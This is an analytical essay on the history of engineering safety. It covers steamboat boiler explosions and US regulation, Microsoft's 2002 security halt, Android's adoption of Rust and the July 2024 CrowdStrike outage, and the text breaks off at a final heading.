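Extra pressure could also save lives. A boat that lost power in a swift current might hit the rocks or another boat, and *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) reports that such collisions drowned many more passengers than boilers killed. Safety valves let steam out just when engineers needed it most, so engineers habitually disabled them. Some crews had worse reasons, such as racing. When a rival boat overtook one captain, he jumped on his safety valve and swore he would either "beat her, or else blow up".

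### How a boiler failed

A typical western boiler was an iron cylinder 32 feet long and 42 inches across, lying on its side with a fire under one end. Its wall was a quarter inch thick. Two large tubes, called flues, carried hot gas from the fire through the water. A boat might have seven such boilers side by side.

Steam pressure tries to split a cylinder along its length. The stress in the wall is roughly

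stress = pressure × radius ÷ thickness.

At 110 psi, the iron in this boiler carried a stress of 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25 = 9,240 psi. At 200 psi, which some boats exceeded by the mid-1850s, the stress was 16,800 psi. If corrosion halved the wall's thickness, the stress doubled. Rivet holes and poor iron weakened the wall further.

Low water was the other great danger. Water kept the flues cool, but only about an inch covered them in a western boiler, compared with six or seven inches in a low-pressure boiler. If the level fell, the exposed iron could become red-hot, soften and give way. The main engine drove the pump that fed the boiler, so the pump stopped whenever the boat stopped at a landing, while the fire kept burning. Most explosions happened at or near docks.

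Water under pressure stays liquid well above its normal boiling point, so when a boiler's wall splits, much of the water turns to steam at once. When the *Knoxville* exploded at New Orleans in December 1850, one of its boilers flew through the cabin of a neighbouring boat and landed in the ladies' cabin of another.

Engineers knew a great deal about engines but very little about boilers. They did not understand how pressure built up inside them or how corrosion affected them. Some thought the water broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded, and others blamed electricity. Engineers fitted safety valves meant to open at a set pressure and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising.

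Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studies accidents, gave two reasons for this in her essay *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992; reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). She wrote that the designers did not know what went on in a boiler and that they assumed operators would be careful and capable. But some steamboat engineers had trained for only three months, and one experienced captain thought that barely one in twenty could do the calculation for a safety valve.

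### The explosions and the Franklin Institute

The first deadly explosion was on the *Washington*, near Marietta, Ohio, in June 1816. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097 between 1816 and 1848. Later historians' estimates of the deaths range from 2,221 to 3,270. About four-fifths of the deaths occurred on the western rivers.

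In February 1830, the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed perhaps 60 people. Congress asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to find a remedy. He learned from a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, was already studying the problem, and he offered to pay for experiments. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* puts the original budget at about $1,500 and calls it the first federal money for private research.

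The researchers built a small boiler with glass walls and a larger one of iron, and used them to test the popular theories one at a time. They showed that water did not break down into hydrogen inside a boiler. They also found that adding water to a boiler full of overheated steam lowered the pressure, and that adding more lowered it further, contrary to the belief that the pressure would jump. At a quarry outside Philadelphia, they raised the pressure in boilers gradually and produced explosions just as violent as those expected from a sudden rise. Many river engineers had believed that only a sudden rise could cause an explosion.

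They also found a fault in the melting plugs. French law required plugs made of an alloy that melted at a set temperature, but steam pressure could squeeze out some of the metals and change the melting point. Alexander Dallas Bache, who led the work, solved this by enclosing the alloy in a tube that shielded it from the pressure but still let heat reach it. A second team measured how iron and copper lost strength at high temperatures.

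The Franklin Institute published its findings on explosions in 1836 and on materials in 1837. But it printed only 500 separate copies of the explosions report, which also ran in instalments in its journal, and few people who worked on the rivers knew of it. In 1849, more than a decade later, the government issued 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the study. Even then, some engineers were not interested. On the day the *Knoxville* exploded, a boy had offered its engineer a pamphlet on boiler explosions, but the engineer replied that he understood his business and had no use for such books.

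### The weak Act and the strong one

Many politicians thought government should leave the owners alone. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat one safety bill, said that he had travelled widely by steamboat without an accident, and that he always asked on boarding whether the machinery was in good order.

The explosion of the *Moselle* near Cincinnati in April 1838 changed enough votes for Congress to pass the first federal safety regulation. Langlois and colleagues put the dead at 151, while *Invention & Technology* reports more than 300 people aboard and 117 survivors. The Act required an inspection every six months but did not say what the inspector should check. Owners paid him $5 for each inspection, his only income from the work, so he had little reason to fail a boat. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The Act also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court,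 but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them.

In 1852 Congress replaced this arrangement for passenger boats with a federal inspection service that could order changes at any time. Inspectors had to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working level. Water hardly expands when the pressure drops, so a weak boiler would leak or split without exploding. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots. Each boat had to have a reliable supply of water to its boilers and a safety valve in a locked case, so the crew could not hold it down.

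The Act also limited working pressure, to 110 psi according to Langlois and colleagues or 150 psi according to Bernhardt. Inspectors were often satisfied if they could keep boats to 170 psi, according to Bernhardt. If the limit was 110 psi, inspectors tested boilers to no more than 165 psi, so some boats ran their boilers at a higher pressure than the test had reached.

A committee in Philadelphia had recommended two of these measures, pressure tests and a locked safety valve, 35 years earlier, in 1817, but the state legislature ignored it. Neither measure required knowing why boilers exploded. The historian Louis Hunter judged that the deaths were not excessive given how much the West depended on the steamboat. He may be right about the steamboat's value, but the West could have had steamboats with tested boilers, which weakens the argument that makers should release early and repair later.

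### How much the law achieved

Langlois and colleagues estimated how far passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers each year, and how many explosions and deaths there were per mile. Multiplying their rates by their mileage gives these totals:

| Years | Person-miles (billions) | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion | Deaths per billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38 | 3.0 | 63 | 735 | 21 | 246 |
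| 1839–44 | 4.8 | 48 | 366 | 9.9 | 76 |
| 1845–52 | 12.0 | 103 | 1,191 | 8.6 | 99 |
| 1853–60 | 20.8 | 47 | 578 | 2.3 | 28 |

Deaths per mile fell by 72 per cent between the last two periods. The average explosion still killed about 12 people, so the improvement came from fewer explosions per mile.

The table also shows a large fall before 1852. Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect of the 1838 Act, and they credit the early improvement to better machinery and management. They add that steamboat boilers killed people at about the rate that cars did for much of the twentieth century. That comparison makes steamboats look safer than they were because it leaves out deaths from fires and sinkings. Improvement had also slowed by the 1840s. The explosion rate was falling only a little, and the death rate was higher in 1845–52 than in the previous six years, though a few bad explosions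 could account for that.

The three economists estimated what the 1852 Act added by projecting the earlier trend forward. Their projection implies about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with the 47 that happened. At 12 deaths per explosion, the difference is about 1,000 lives. The actual rate was 77 per cent below the projection in 1853 but only 42 per cent below it in 1860. If the projection is right, part of the law's effect was to bring forward an improvement that would have come later without it.

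Shortly before the 1852 law, many boats also installed the "doctor pump", which kept feeding water to the boilers while the boat was stopped. Glass water gauges and stronger boiler ends were spreading too. To check whether these changes explained the fall, the economists reran their analysis as if the law had come in 1848 or 1850, and found no significant drop at either date. This is evidence that the law had an effect, but pumps and inspectors arrived too close together for eight years of data to separate their effects fully. David Denault, one of the three economists, had been more sceptical in his 1993 doctoral thesis. According to Bernhardt, he concluded that nobody could show that the inspection service had reduced deaths, and that research on boiler strength had done more. The law probably accounts for a substantial share of the 72 per cent fall, but not all of it.

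The Act did not cover locomotives or factory boilers, which kept exploding. In 1905 boilers killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain. Leveson credits Britain's record to strict standards that were properly enforced. Fressoz writes in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* that France set official standards for boilers while the British government relied on industrialists to regulate themselves, so the standards did not have to come from the state.

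The worst steamboat explosion came 13 years after the 1852 Act, in April 1865, when the *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi near Memphis. It was licensed to carry 376 people but had more than 2,000 aboard, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons. Estimates of the dead run from about 1,200 to 1,800, and *Steamboat Act of 1838 and 1852* says the toll probably exceeded the *Titanic*'s. Design World attributes the explosion to low water that shifted inside the boilers and splashed against hot spots on the walls. It also says there were no uniform rules for boilers at the time, but the 1852 Act had set them. Those rules did not stop the boat from leaving with over five times its permitted load. Even on the lowest estimate, this explosion killed about twice as many people as all the explosions on the western rivers from 1853 to 1860.

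### Does software repeat the pattern?

Leveson argued that computing was following the same pattern as steam power. Hardware had improved rapidly, as steam engines had, while the methods for writing dependable software lagged behind, as boilers had. Programmers were adopting new techniques without testing whether they worked. One was to rely on several separately written versions of a program, even though she and John Knight had found shared mistakes in such versions. When something went wrong, people blamed the operator, as they had blamed the steamboat engineer.

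Her clearest example is the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with radiation. Earlier machines had physical devices that prevented an overdose. The designers left these out because they trusted the software to do the same job. After massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some fatal, the company added them.

She wanted engineers to make computers safer rather than stop using them. Her model was Elihu Thomson, an inventor who thought high-voltage electricity too dangerous and set out to design devices that would make it safe. Watt had campaigned against high-pressure steam and Thomas Edison against high voltage, both with limited success. For software, she recommended keeping critical programs simple. She praised a Canadian nuclear plant whose emergency shutdown program had about 6,000 lines, and criticised a British design with 100,000 lines that combined the shutdown system with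 the ordinary controls. She was also wary of badly written rules. Britain's strict regulations on electrical wiring may have prevented fires, but critics blamed them for slowing the spread of electricity.

The comparison works well for accidents because, in both cases, makers sold a product before they understood how it failed, then relied on safety devices that users had reasons to switch off. It works less well for security because a boiler has no attacker. Iron corrodes slowly, so a boiler that passes its test will probably still be sound a month later, but a program that passes every test can become unsafe in that time, without any change to its code, because somebody has found a way to break into it.

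Software also differs from boilers in how damage spreads. Most western boats had much the same engine and the same badly placed pump, so they had a shared fault in the sense used earlier. But each boat had to run low on water separately before that fault could cause an explosion, and an explosion at Memphis did not damage a boiler in Pittsburgh. In software, an attacker or a single bad update can trigger the same fault in millions of places within hours.

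Software is easier to repair than steamboat boilers were. Steamboat owners had to buy a doctor pump for every boat and find someone to fit it, while a software company can send a patch to all its customers overnight. Early release is therefore easier to defend for software than for boilers, provided the company hears about the fault in time and the harm can be undone.

Software failures may also be easier for the public to ignore. Congress acted after explosions that killed dozens of people at once, in front of crowds. In a discussion of Leveson's essay in *A Fire Code for Software?*, Jones (2018) responded to an estimate that software kills or permanently injures 200 people a year by writing that nobody would notice unless they were all hurt at the same time.

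## Microsoft's halt in 2002 and Android's change of programming language

Congress had to force steamboat owners to test their boilers, but Microsoft and Google later let security catch up without a law compelling them. In 2002 Microsoft stopped developing Windows for two months so that its engineers could look for vulnerabilities. From about 2019 Google wrote a growing share of the new code for Android, its phone operating system, in languages that rule out a whole class of vulnerabilities. Microsoft gave up development time to improve security, while Google claims that its change improved security and also made development faster.

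### The worms of 2001 and Gates's memo

In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through computers running Microsoft's web server. Worms are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another without anyone's help. Microsoft first responded with tools for its customers, which Steve Lipner, its director of security assurance, described in Stevenson's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. One tool locked down the web server, and another let a company distribute patches to its own machines. These tools helped customers protect the software they already had, but Microsoft had not yet changed how it wrote new software.

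On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent every employee a memo, which is reprinted in full in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). Gates wrote that the company had won customers by adding features, but that these would not matter unless people trusted the software. Whenever engineers had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, "we need to choose security". He wanted computing to become as dependable as electricity, water and the telephone. His reasons were partly commercial, since he feared that customers would not adopt .NET, Microsoft's new platform. Microsoft had already won its market, so it had less to gain from shipping early than the young companies in Anderson's account.

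Gates's example of a good decision was a change to the Outlook mail program that stopped viruses from spreading by email. The Register replied that it had taken years of public humiliation for Microsoft to make the change. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) advised readers to judge the company by what it did next.

### Two months without new code

Microsoft had already tried a halt on a smaller scale. In late 2001, the 1,000 to 2,000 people building the component that runs .NET programs stopped all work except security before its release. Lipner's group copied the plan for Windows. In the last week of January 2002, about four people trained 8,500 colleagues, filling a 950-person hall ten times. From 1 February until the end of March, everyone who contributed to Windows worked only on security. Directions on Microsoft (2002), an independent analyst firm, confirmed that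 the Windows division had stopped writing new code.

The engineers began with threat models. For each part of Windows, they listed what an attacker might want to reach, worked out the possible routes, and checked whether anything blocked each one. They used the models to decide which code to read first. They also attacked their own product and looked for features they could switch off. A developer had to sign off on every file in Windows. Although the sample code that came with Windows didn't run as part of it, Lipner gave that code top priority because outside programmers copied it into their own products with as few changes as possible.

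Some of the most useful results were design changes. Windows programs load shared files of code by name, and older versions of Windows looked for them first in the folder where the user was working. An attacker who could put a file with the right name in that folder could get Windows to run it. After the halt, Windows looked in its own system folder first, so it no longer ran the planted file.

By July the effort had cost more than $100 million, mostly because of the halt, according to *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002). The halt took about 1,400 person-years (8,500 people for two months), so $100 million is roughly $70,000 per person-year. That is close to a salary, which suggests that the figure leaves out any sales Microsoft lost by releasing later. Lipner told Stevenson in an interview that September that he expected the new server version of Windows by the end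 of the year. It came out in April 2003 as Windows Server 2003, and the halt may explain part of the delay. The teams behind Office, the SQL Server database and other products held their own halts, each lasting one to two months.

### The Security Development Lifecycle

A halt near the end of a project comes too late to change much of the design. Microsoft therefore spread the same checks over the whole life of a product. According to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, senior leaders authorised this process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), about two years after the memo. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, described six phases:

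1. **Requirements.** The product team gets an adviser from a central security team and sets its security goals.
2. **Design.** The team builds threat models and decides which features to leave off by default, so that attackers can reach less of the code.
3. **Implementation.** Programmers follow coding rules and read one another's code. They run static analysers and use fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed input to see whether it breaks.
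4. **Verification.** While outside users try a test version, the team repeats the 2002 exercise on a smaller scale and includes old code that nobody has changed.
5. **Release.** Two to six months before the product is finished, the central team carries out a Final Security Review.
6. **Response.** After release, the company investigates each reported vulnerability and corrects the tools or training that let it through.

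If the review in the fifth phase finds a pattern of vulnerabilities, the product team must return to the phase that should have prevented them. Lipner and Howard considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the process. They expected that experts hired to break into a product at the end of development would find too few of its flaws to make it secure. By 2005 Microsoft was making the SDL mandatory for any software that handled personal data, served organisations or connected to a network. A stand-alone game for small children, for example, was exempt.

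In *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building More Secure Software*, Michael Howard amended Raymond's slogan that enough eyeballs make all bugs shallow. He added that the people reading the code must have both training and a reason to care. The volunteers who read Linux code had chosen to do it, but Microsoft had to give its employees a reason by making security part of their job.

### What the counts show

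In 2004 Microsoft compared the number of security bulletins, which it uses to announce vulnerabilities, before and after the changes. The Windows figures cover bulletins rated critical or important during each version's first 320 days on sale. The other figures cover equal periods before and after the update that contained the results of each team's halt.

| Product | Before | After | Length of each period |
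|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000, then Windows Server 2003 | 40 | 9 | 320 days |
| SQL Server 2000 | 13 | 3 | 15 months |
| Exchange 2000 (mail server) | 7 | 1 | 21 months |

Chance is unlikely to explain these results. If nothing had changed, each bulletin would be equally likely to fall in either period. A result at least as favourable as 9 out of 49 would then occur less than once in 100,000 tries. The SQL Server result would occur about once in 94 tries and the Exchange result about once in 28.

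Other counts show a somewhat smaller fall for Windows. Naraine (2005), in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, reported 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a drop of 61 per cent, compared with 78 per cent in the table. Hensing, in *Behind The Scenes*, reported 63 per cent fewer vulnerabilities in the first year. Naraine also reported that Microsoft's bulletins for all products fell from 72 in 2002 to 51 in 2003 and 45 in 2004.

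All these figures come from Microsoft, which also decided what deserved a bulletin and how to rate it. It rated the Windows 2000 bulletins years later, because it had no formal scale when that version came out. One bulletin can cover several vulnerabilities. The SQL Server and Exchange figures may also overstate the improvement, since people may already have found the easiest flaws before the update. But researchers probably searched harder for flaws in Microsoft's products after the worms, which would hide some of the improvement. A large fall is likely, though its exact size is uncertain. Lipner and Howard themselves thought it was too early for firm conclusions.

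### Why Slammer and Blaster still struck

On 25 January 2003, a year and ten days after the memo, a worm called Slammer attacked SQL Server. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines, too fast for anyone to respond by hand. It infected at least 75,000 in all. Ten days earlier, Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) had reported that Russ Cooper, who had long followed Microsoft's security, thought the company still had to do more.

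Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months before. According to New Scientist's *Slammer worm chokes the internet*, some experts thought the patch was hard to install, which may have left more machines exposed. The worm also infected other companies' programs that had a small version of the database built in, and people who owned those programs may not have known they had the database. A longer halt at Microsoft would have done little for these people. They needed patches that installed themselves, which Gates had asked for in his memo.

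The Blaster worm is a harder case for Microsoft. The company released a patch on 16 July 2003, and at least three groups published working exploits within a week, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Blaster Worm Exploits RPC DCOM Vulnerability* (2003). The worm was spreading by 11 August, so customers had 26 days to install the patch. It infected at least 100,000 Windows systems and caused millions of dollars in damage, according to *The Blaster Worm* (Bailey, Cooke and colleagues, 2005).

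The flaw was also in Windows Server 2003, which had gone through the whole halt. Thousands of trained people had missed it when they searched the code, even though a developer had signed off on each file. In September Microsoft patched several more vulnerabilities in the same part of Windows. Redmond Channel Partner's *DCOM Hole That Enabled Blaster Wider Than Originally Thought* (2003) reported that two of them could give an attacker complete control, and that they also affected Windows Server 2003.

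Even so, Blaster did not infect Windows Server 2003. After the halt, Microsoft had built the system with a compiler option that places a check value in memory next to the data an attacker would want to overwrite. If the value changes, the program stops. Microsoft's *Why Blaster did not infect Windows Server 2003* explains that the check detected the worm's attack and shut down the affected service. A crash is bad for a server, but much better than an intrusion.

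The halt therefore protected Windows Server 2003 against a flaw that the review had missed, but it could not help the older versions already in use. MCP Magazine's *Viewpoint* (2003) predicted that server systems built under the new rules would take several years to make up even half of those in use, and that desktop computers would take longer.

### What memory safety means

Slammer and Blaster both exploited a buffer overflow. If a program reserves room for a 20-character name and somebody sends 300 characters, the other 280 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. If that includes the address of the program's next instruction, a sender who chooses the characters carefully can make the computer run their own code. Another common mistake is to keep using a piece of memory after giving it back, when the system may have stored something else there.

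Most operating systems are written in C and C++, which largely leave it to the programmer to avoid such mistakes. Memory-safe languages prevent them. Java does so partly by managing memory while the program runs, which suits phone apps but gives too little control for the lowest layers of an operating system. Rust, a newer language, gives about as much control as C++. Its compiler rejects code that breaks strict rules about which part of the program owns each piece of memory and how long other parts may use it. Other checks, such as whether a position lies inside a list, happen while the program runs.

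Some tasks, such as controlling hardware, need operations that the compiler cannot check. Programmers mark the code that contains these operations "unsafe" and take responsibility for it. Unsafe code makes up about 4 per cent of Android's Rust code, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), a report from Google's Android team. Most of Rust's other checks still apply to unsafe code.

Memory safety was already a familiar idea in 2002. Lipner told Stevenson that a programmer could not write a buffer overflow in .NET's managed code. But Windows was mostly written in C and C++, so Microsoft's engineers had to look for overflows one at a time.

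### Why Google left the old code alone

To make Android safer, Google chose to use memory-safe languages for new code instead of rewriting the whole platform in Rust. Over 70 per cent of the platform's code was memory-unsafe, and Android Open Source Project's *Memory unsafety* says rewriting all of it "isn't feasible". By Android 13, about 21 per cent of new code in C, C++ and Rust was in Rust, according to Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022).

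Google (2024) later argued that this choice was also the better use of engineers' time. Like OpenBSD's old code, Android's had fewer vulnerabilities left as people repaired it. If λ is the average life of a vulnerability in years, the density after t years is

density at t = density when new × e^(−t/λ).

If vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average, which matches Google's experience, new code has 7.4 times as many per line as five-year-old code. A study of open-source projects found longer lifetimes, which lower the ratio to 3.4. For a team that can write a million lines a year, using Rust instead of C++ for a million lines of new features therefore avoids 3.4 to 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities as rewriting a million lines of five-year-old code in Rust.

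Google also simulated a company that moves its new code to memory-safe languages over ten years while its total code doubles every six years. In the simulation, memory-safety vulnerabilities fell sharply even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing, because most of that code was getting older.

Howard gave the opposite advice at Microsoft. He told engineers to review the oldest code first and called age the best single indicator of how many vulnerabilities to expect, because the programmers who wrote old code knew less about attacks and used less secure libraries. The two findings can both be true. Much of Microsoft's old code dated from before the worms, when few people were looking for its flaws, whereas Android's engineers had been testing and repairing theirs for years. Code becomes safer with age only if somebody searches it for flaws. Google's formula also relies on vulnerabilities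 that people have found, so old code that nobody examines will look safer than it is.

A flaw that Google patched in November 2026 suggests how long the remaining ones can last. It was a buffer overflow in a C++ file that makes preview images, and could let an attacker take over a phone without the owner touching anything. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) reported that the file carried a 2017 copyright notice, although nobody had established when the flaw appeared. It affected every supported version of Android, and Google had not said whether it also affected the 43.6 per cent of active devices running versions too old to get the patch.

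### How far Android improved

Memory-safety flaws made up 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 per cent in 2024. Vander Stoep reported that the share fell below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025.

The share of memory-safety flaws can fall simply because other vulnerabilities become more common, so the counts matter too. Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) gives 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and a projected 36 for 2024, a drop of 84 per cent. Combining these counts with Google's shares implies that total vulnerabilities fell from about 293 to 150, while those of other kinds rose from about 70 to 114. Memory safety did improve. The rise in other vulnerabilities may reflect more code or more searching, and Rust would not prevent most of them, since they include errors unrelated to memory, such as a missing password check.

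Rust was only part of the reason for the fall. Programmers also wrote new code in Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe, and Google acknowledged that its work to make the old C and C++ code safer may have helped.

Vander Stoep reported a much larger difference between the languages themselves. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines for C and C++.

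One flaw is weak evidence for a rate. If the true average for that much code were 4.7 flaws, Google would have a 5 per cent chance of finding one or none, so the density could be as high as 0.95 per million lines. Rust code is also young, so people may not have found all its flaws yet. If the typical line is one year old and flaws take 2.5 years on average to surface, people will have found only about a third of them. That raises the upper estimate to about 2.9 per million lines, still about 350 times lower than the figure for C and C++. The older code may well differ in kind, and engineers have had longer to search it, but these differences would have to be very large to explain the gap.

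### Whether safer code was also quicker to deliver

Vander Stoep's figures on speed are more surprising. Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in code review than C++ changes, and changes of similar size needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions. Google withdrew medium and large Rust changes after acceptance about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. These withdrawals, called rollbacks, are disruptive because they can hold up other teams and lead to another round of review.

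To make these comparisons fairer, Google grouped changes by size and looked only at its own Android engineers, many of whom write both languages. The review figures improved noticeably between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep attributes to growing experience with Rust.

But nobody assigned the work at random. Teams may have chosen Rust for new components with clear boundaries and kept C++ for changes to older, more tangled code, which are harder to review and more likely to break something. The engineers who took up Rust first may also have been unusually skilled or keen. Selection of this kind could easily produce a 25 per cent difference in review time. A fourfold difference in rollbacks is harder to explain this way, though selection could still have exaggerated it. Google could test this by giving similar tasks in the same component to engineers using each language.

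Review is also only one part of the work. Vander Stoep gives no figure for how long engineers took to write the code, and Rust's compiler makes them correct mistakes before a reviewer sees them. The evidence makes it plausible that Rust speeds up delivery at Google, but does not establish how large the gain is, or that a company with no Rust experience would see any gain in its first year.

### The near miss

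The one vulnerability Vander Stoep counted was in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder. It was a buffer overflow in unsafe Rust, and The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 8.1 out of 10. Google found and fixed it before any public release.

Android's second defence was its memory allocator, the component that hands out memory to programs. It puts forbidden zones around large blocks, and any program that writes into one crashes. This made the flaw impossible to exploit, and the crashes helped engineers find it. However, the crash reports did not make clear that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the response until Google corrected them. A compiler check served as the same kind of defence when it stopped Blaster on Windows Server 2003.

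A month after Vander Stoep's report, the Linux kernel, on which Android runs, received its first CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities) for Rust code. The flaw was in a driver that passes messages between parts of Android, and it arose when two parts of the code changed the same list at once. It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash* says that an attacker could not use it to take control. However, OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) lists a severity of 7.8, on a rating that assumes an attacker could also read or alter data. Adding this flaw to Google's count would double the density of vulnerabilities in Rust code to 0.4 per million lines. The kernel's developers announced more than 150 flaws in C code at the same time.

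### Must security cost speed?

Microsoft's halt slowed development, though it may eventually have paid for itself. *What security push?*, from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, reports a Microsoft employee's estimate that responding to a major flaw often cost the company close to $1 million. CERIAS could not confirm the figure. If it is right and each bulletin represents one such flaw, the drop in bulletins from the 2002 level saved Microsoft about $48 million over 2003 and 2004 combined. If savings had continued at the 2004 rate, the company would have recovered the $100 million in about four years. This calculation attributes the entire drop to the halt, but it leaves out customers' savings.

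Google also invested in the change in advance. It trained engineers, built tools to connect Rust with C++ and gave $1 million to the foundation that supports the language. The gains took years to arrive. Android's developers began giving priority to safe languages around 2019, and three years later Rust was only about a fifth of new low-level code. A company whose customers are under attack this month cannot wait that long, and Microsoft could not have chosen Rust in 2002 because it did not exist. Stopping to search the code was a reasonable response to a large stock of old flaws, and a pause may also be reasonable for AI developers after an incident.

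Security and speed conflict most when engineers have to find each mistake separately, because the search takes time away from building features. The conflict is much smaller once engineers have a method that prevents that kind of mistake. A company that then keeps writing new code in the old way avoids the work of switching, but it still has to do the reviews, rollbacks and patches, and attacks continue to harm its customers.

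## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Many victims of the Slammer worm in 2003 would have been safe if Microsoft's patch had installed automatically. By 2024, security companies routinely sent out updates that did install automatically, reaching millions of computers within minutes. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a small file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

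Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1 per cent of the total. But large organisations buy CrowdStrike's product, so the failure disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency phone lines. No attacker was involved. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), an outside reviewer agreed that attackers could not exploit the bug, which means it was not a vulnerability.

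### Why the program runs in the core of Windows

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, looks for signs of attack on a computer. Its sensor, installed on each machine, observes which programs start and which files they change, and can block programs that look malicious. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and hardware.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the sensor runs in the kernel so that it can see activity across the whole system and stop a malicious program before it does damage. Running there also lets it load while the computer is starting, early enough to catch malware that launches before ordinary programs do.

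A mistake in kernel code is much more serious than one elsewhere. If a word processor tries to read memory that does not exist, Windows closes only the word processor. The same mistake in kernel code makes Windows stop the whole computer and show a blue error screen, because it can no longer rely on the contents of its own memory.

### Twenty-one inputs defined, twenty supplied

CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. It released new code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second kind of update, Rapid Response Content, contained only data, mostly patterns for the sensor to detect. CrowdStrike sent it to all customers at once.

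In February 2024 CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of its sensor, which could detect attacks that abuse named pipes, the channels through which programs on a computer pass data to one another. A definition file listed 21 inputs (pieces of information about each event) that a detection rule could examine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for 142 days because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never checked that input.

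On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new rules in a file called Channel File 291, and one of them had a real pattern in the 21st position. On each machine, the failure then went like this:

1. Windows notified the sensor that a program had created a named pipe.
2. The sensor prepared a list of 20 memory addresses, one for each input.
3. The new rule required the 21st input, so the sensor read the memory just past the end of the list.
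4. It treated the value it found there as an address and tried to read from it.
5. The address was not valid, so Windows stopped the computer.

The sensor was written in C++. Rust checks that a position in a list exists before reading from it, which would have caught the mistake at the third step. But a program that halts on an error can still crash the computer if it runs in the kernel, so CrowdStrike's programmers would also have had to make the sensor skip the faulty rule and keep running.

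### Why the tests missed it

CrowdStrike had tested the new feature several times. People chose the data for its 12 automated test cases and put a wildcard in the 21st position every time. A stress test on 5 March used a rule designed to match any value. The company then released four rules to customers between 5 March and 24 April, also with wildcards, and all four worked.

These months of use on customers' machines gave no evidence about what would happen when a rule used the 21st input, because none of the rules in use had done so. By the 3/n rule, so many trials without a failure should put a very low limit on the failure rate, but only for rules that don't use that input.

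The last safeguard was a program called the Content Validator, which checked each file before release. It approved the update because it compared the new rules with the definition file, which listed 21 inputs, instead of the sensor's code, which supplied 20. The Stack pointed out that CrowdStrike relied on this validator instead of testing how such updates behaved on real machines.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists three reasons for sending the file straight to customers: the test in March, trust in the validator, and the success of the earlier rules. None of these involved running the new file. Customers who kept their sensors one version behind as a precaution still received the file immediately if that version was 7.11 or later.

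### Seventy-eight minutes and eleven days

CrowdStrike withdrew the file quickly, but the computers took much longer to recover.

| Time (UTC) | Minutes after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 04:09 | 0 | CrowdStrike releases the file |
| 19 July, 05:27 | 78 | CrowdStrike withdraws it |
| 25 July, 00:00 | 8,391 | More than 97% of Windows sensors are online |
| 30 July, 00:00 | 15,591 | About 99% are online |

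In each of those 78 minutes, the file reached an average of about 109,000 of the machines that failed. Computers that were off or offline the whole time were not affected. It was early Friday afternoon in Sydney, and the first reports came from Australia.

Withdrawing the file prevented new failures but did little for machines that already had it. The sensor had saved the file to disk. When a computer restarted, the sensor loaded early, read the file and crashed Windows again, usually before the machine could connect to CrowdStrike and download the correction. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes more than 8 million machines stuck in such loops. Someone generally had to start each machine in recovery mode and delete the file. Many companies encrypt their disks, so their technicians also needed each machine's recovery key. If each repair took 15 minutes,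 8.5 million machines would need about 2.1 million hours of work.

The recovery percentages in CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) cover all the company's Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* misreads them when it says that 97 per cent of affected devices were working by 24 July. If half of all the machines had crashed, for example, a 3 per cent shortfall overall would mean that 6 per cent of the crashed machines were still down. The figure of 99 per cent is about as close to full recovery as this measure can show, because the number of sensors online normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week.

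### What the outage cost

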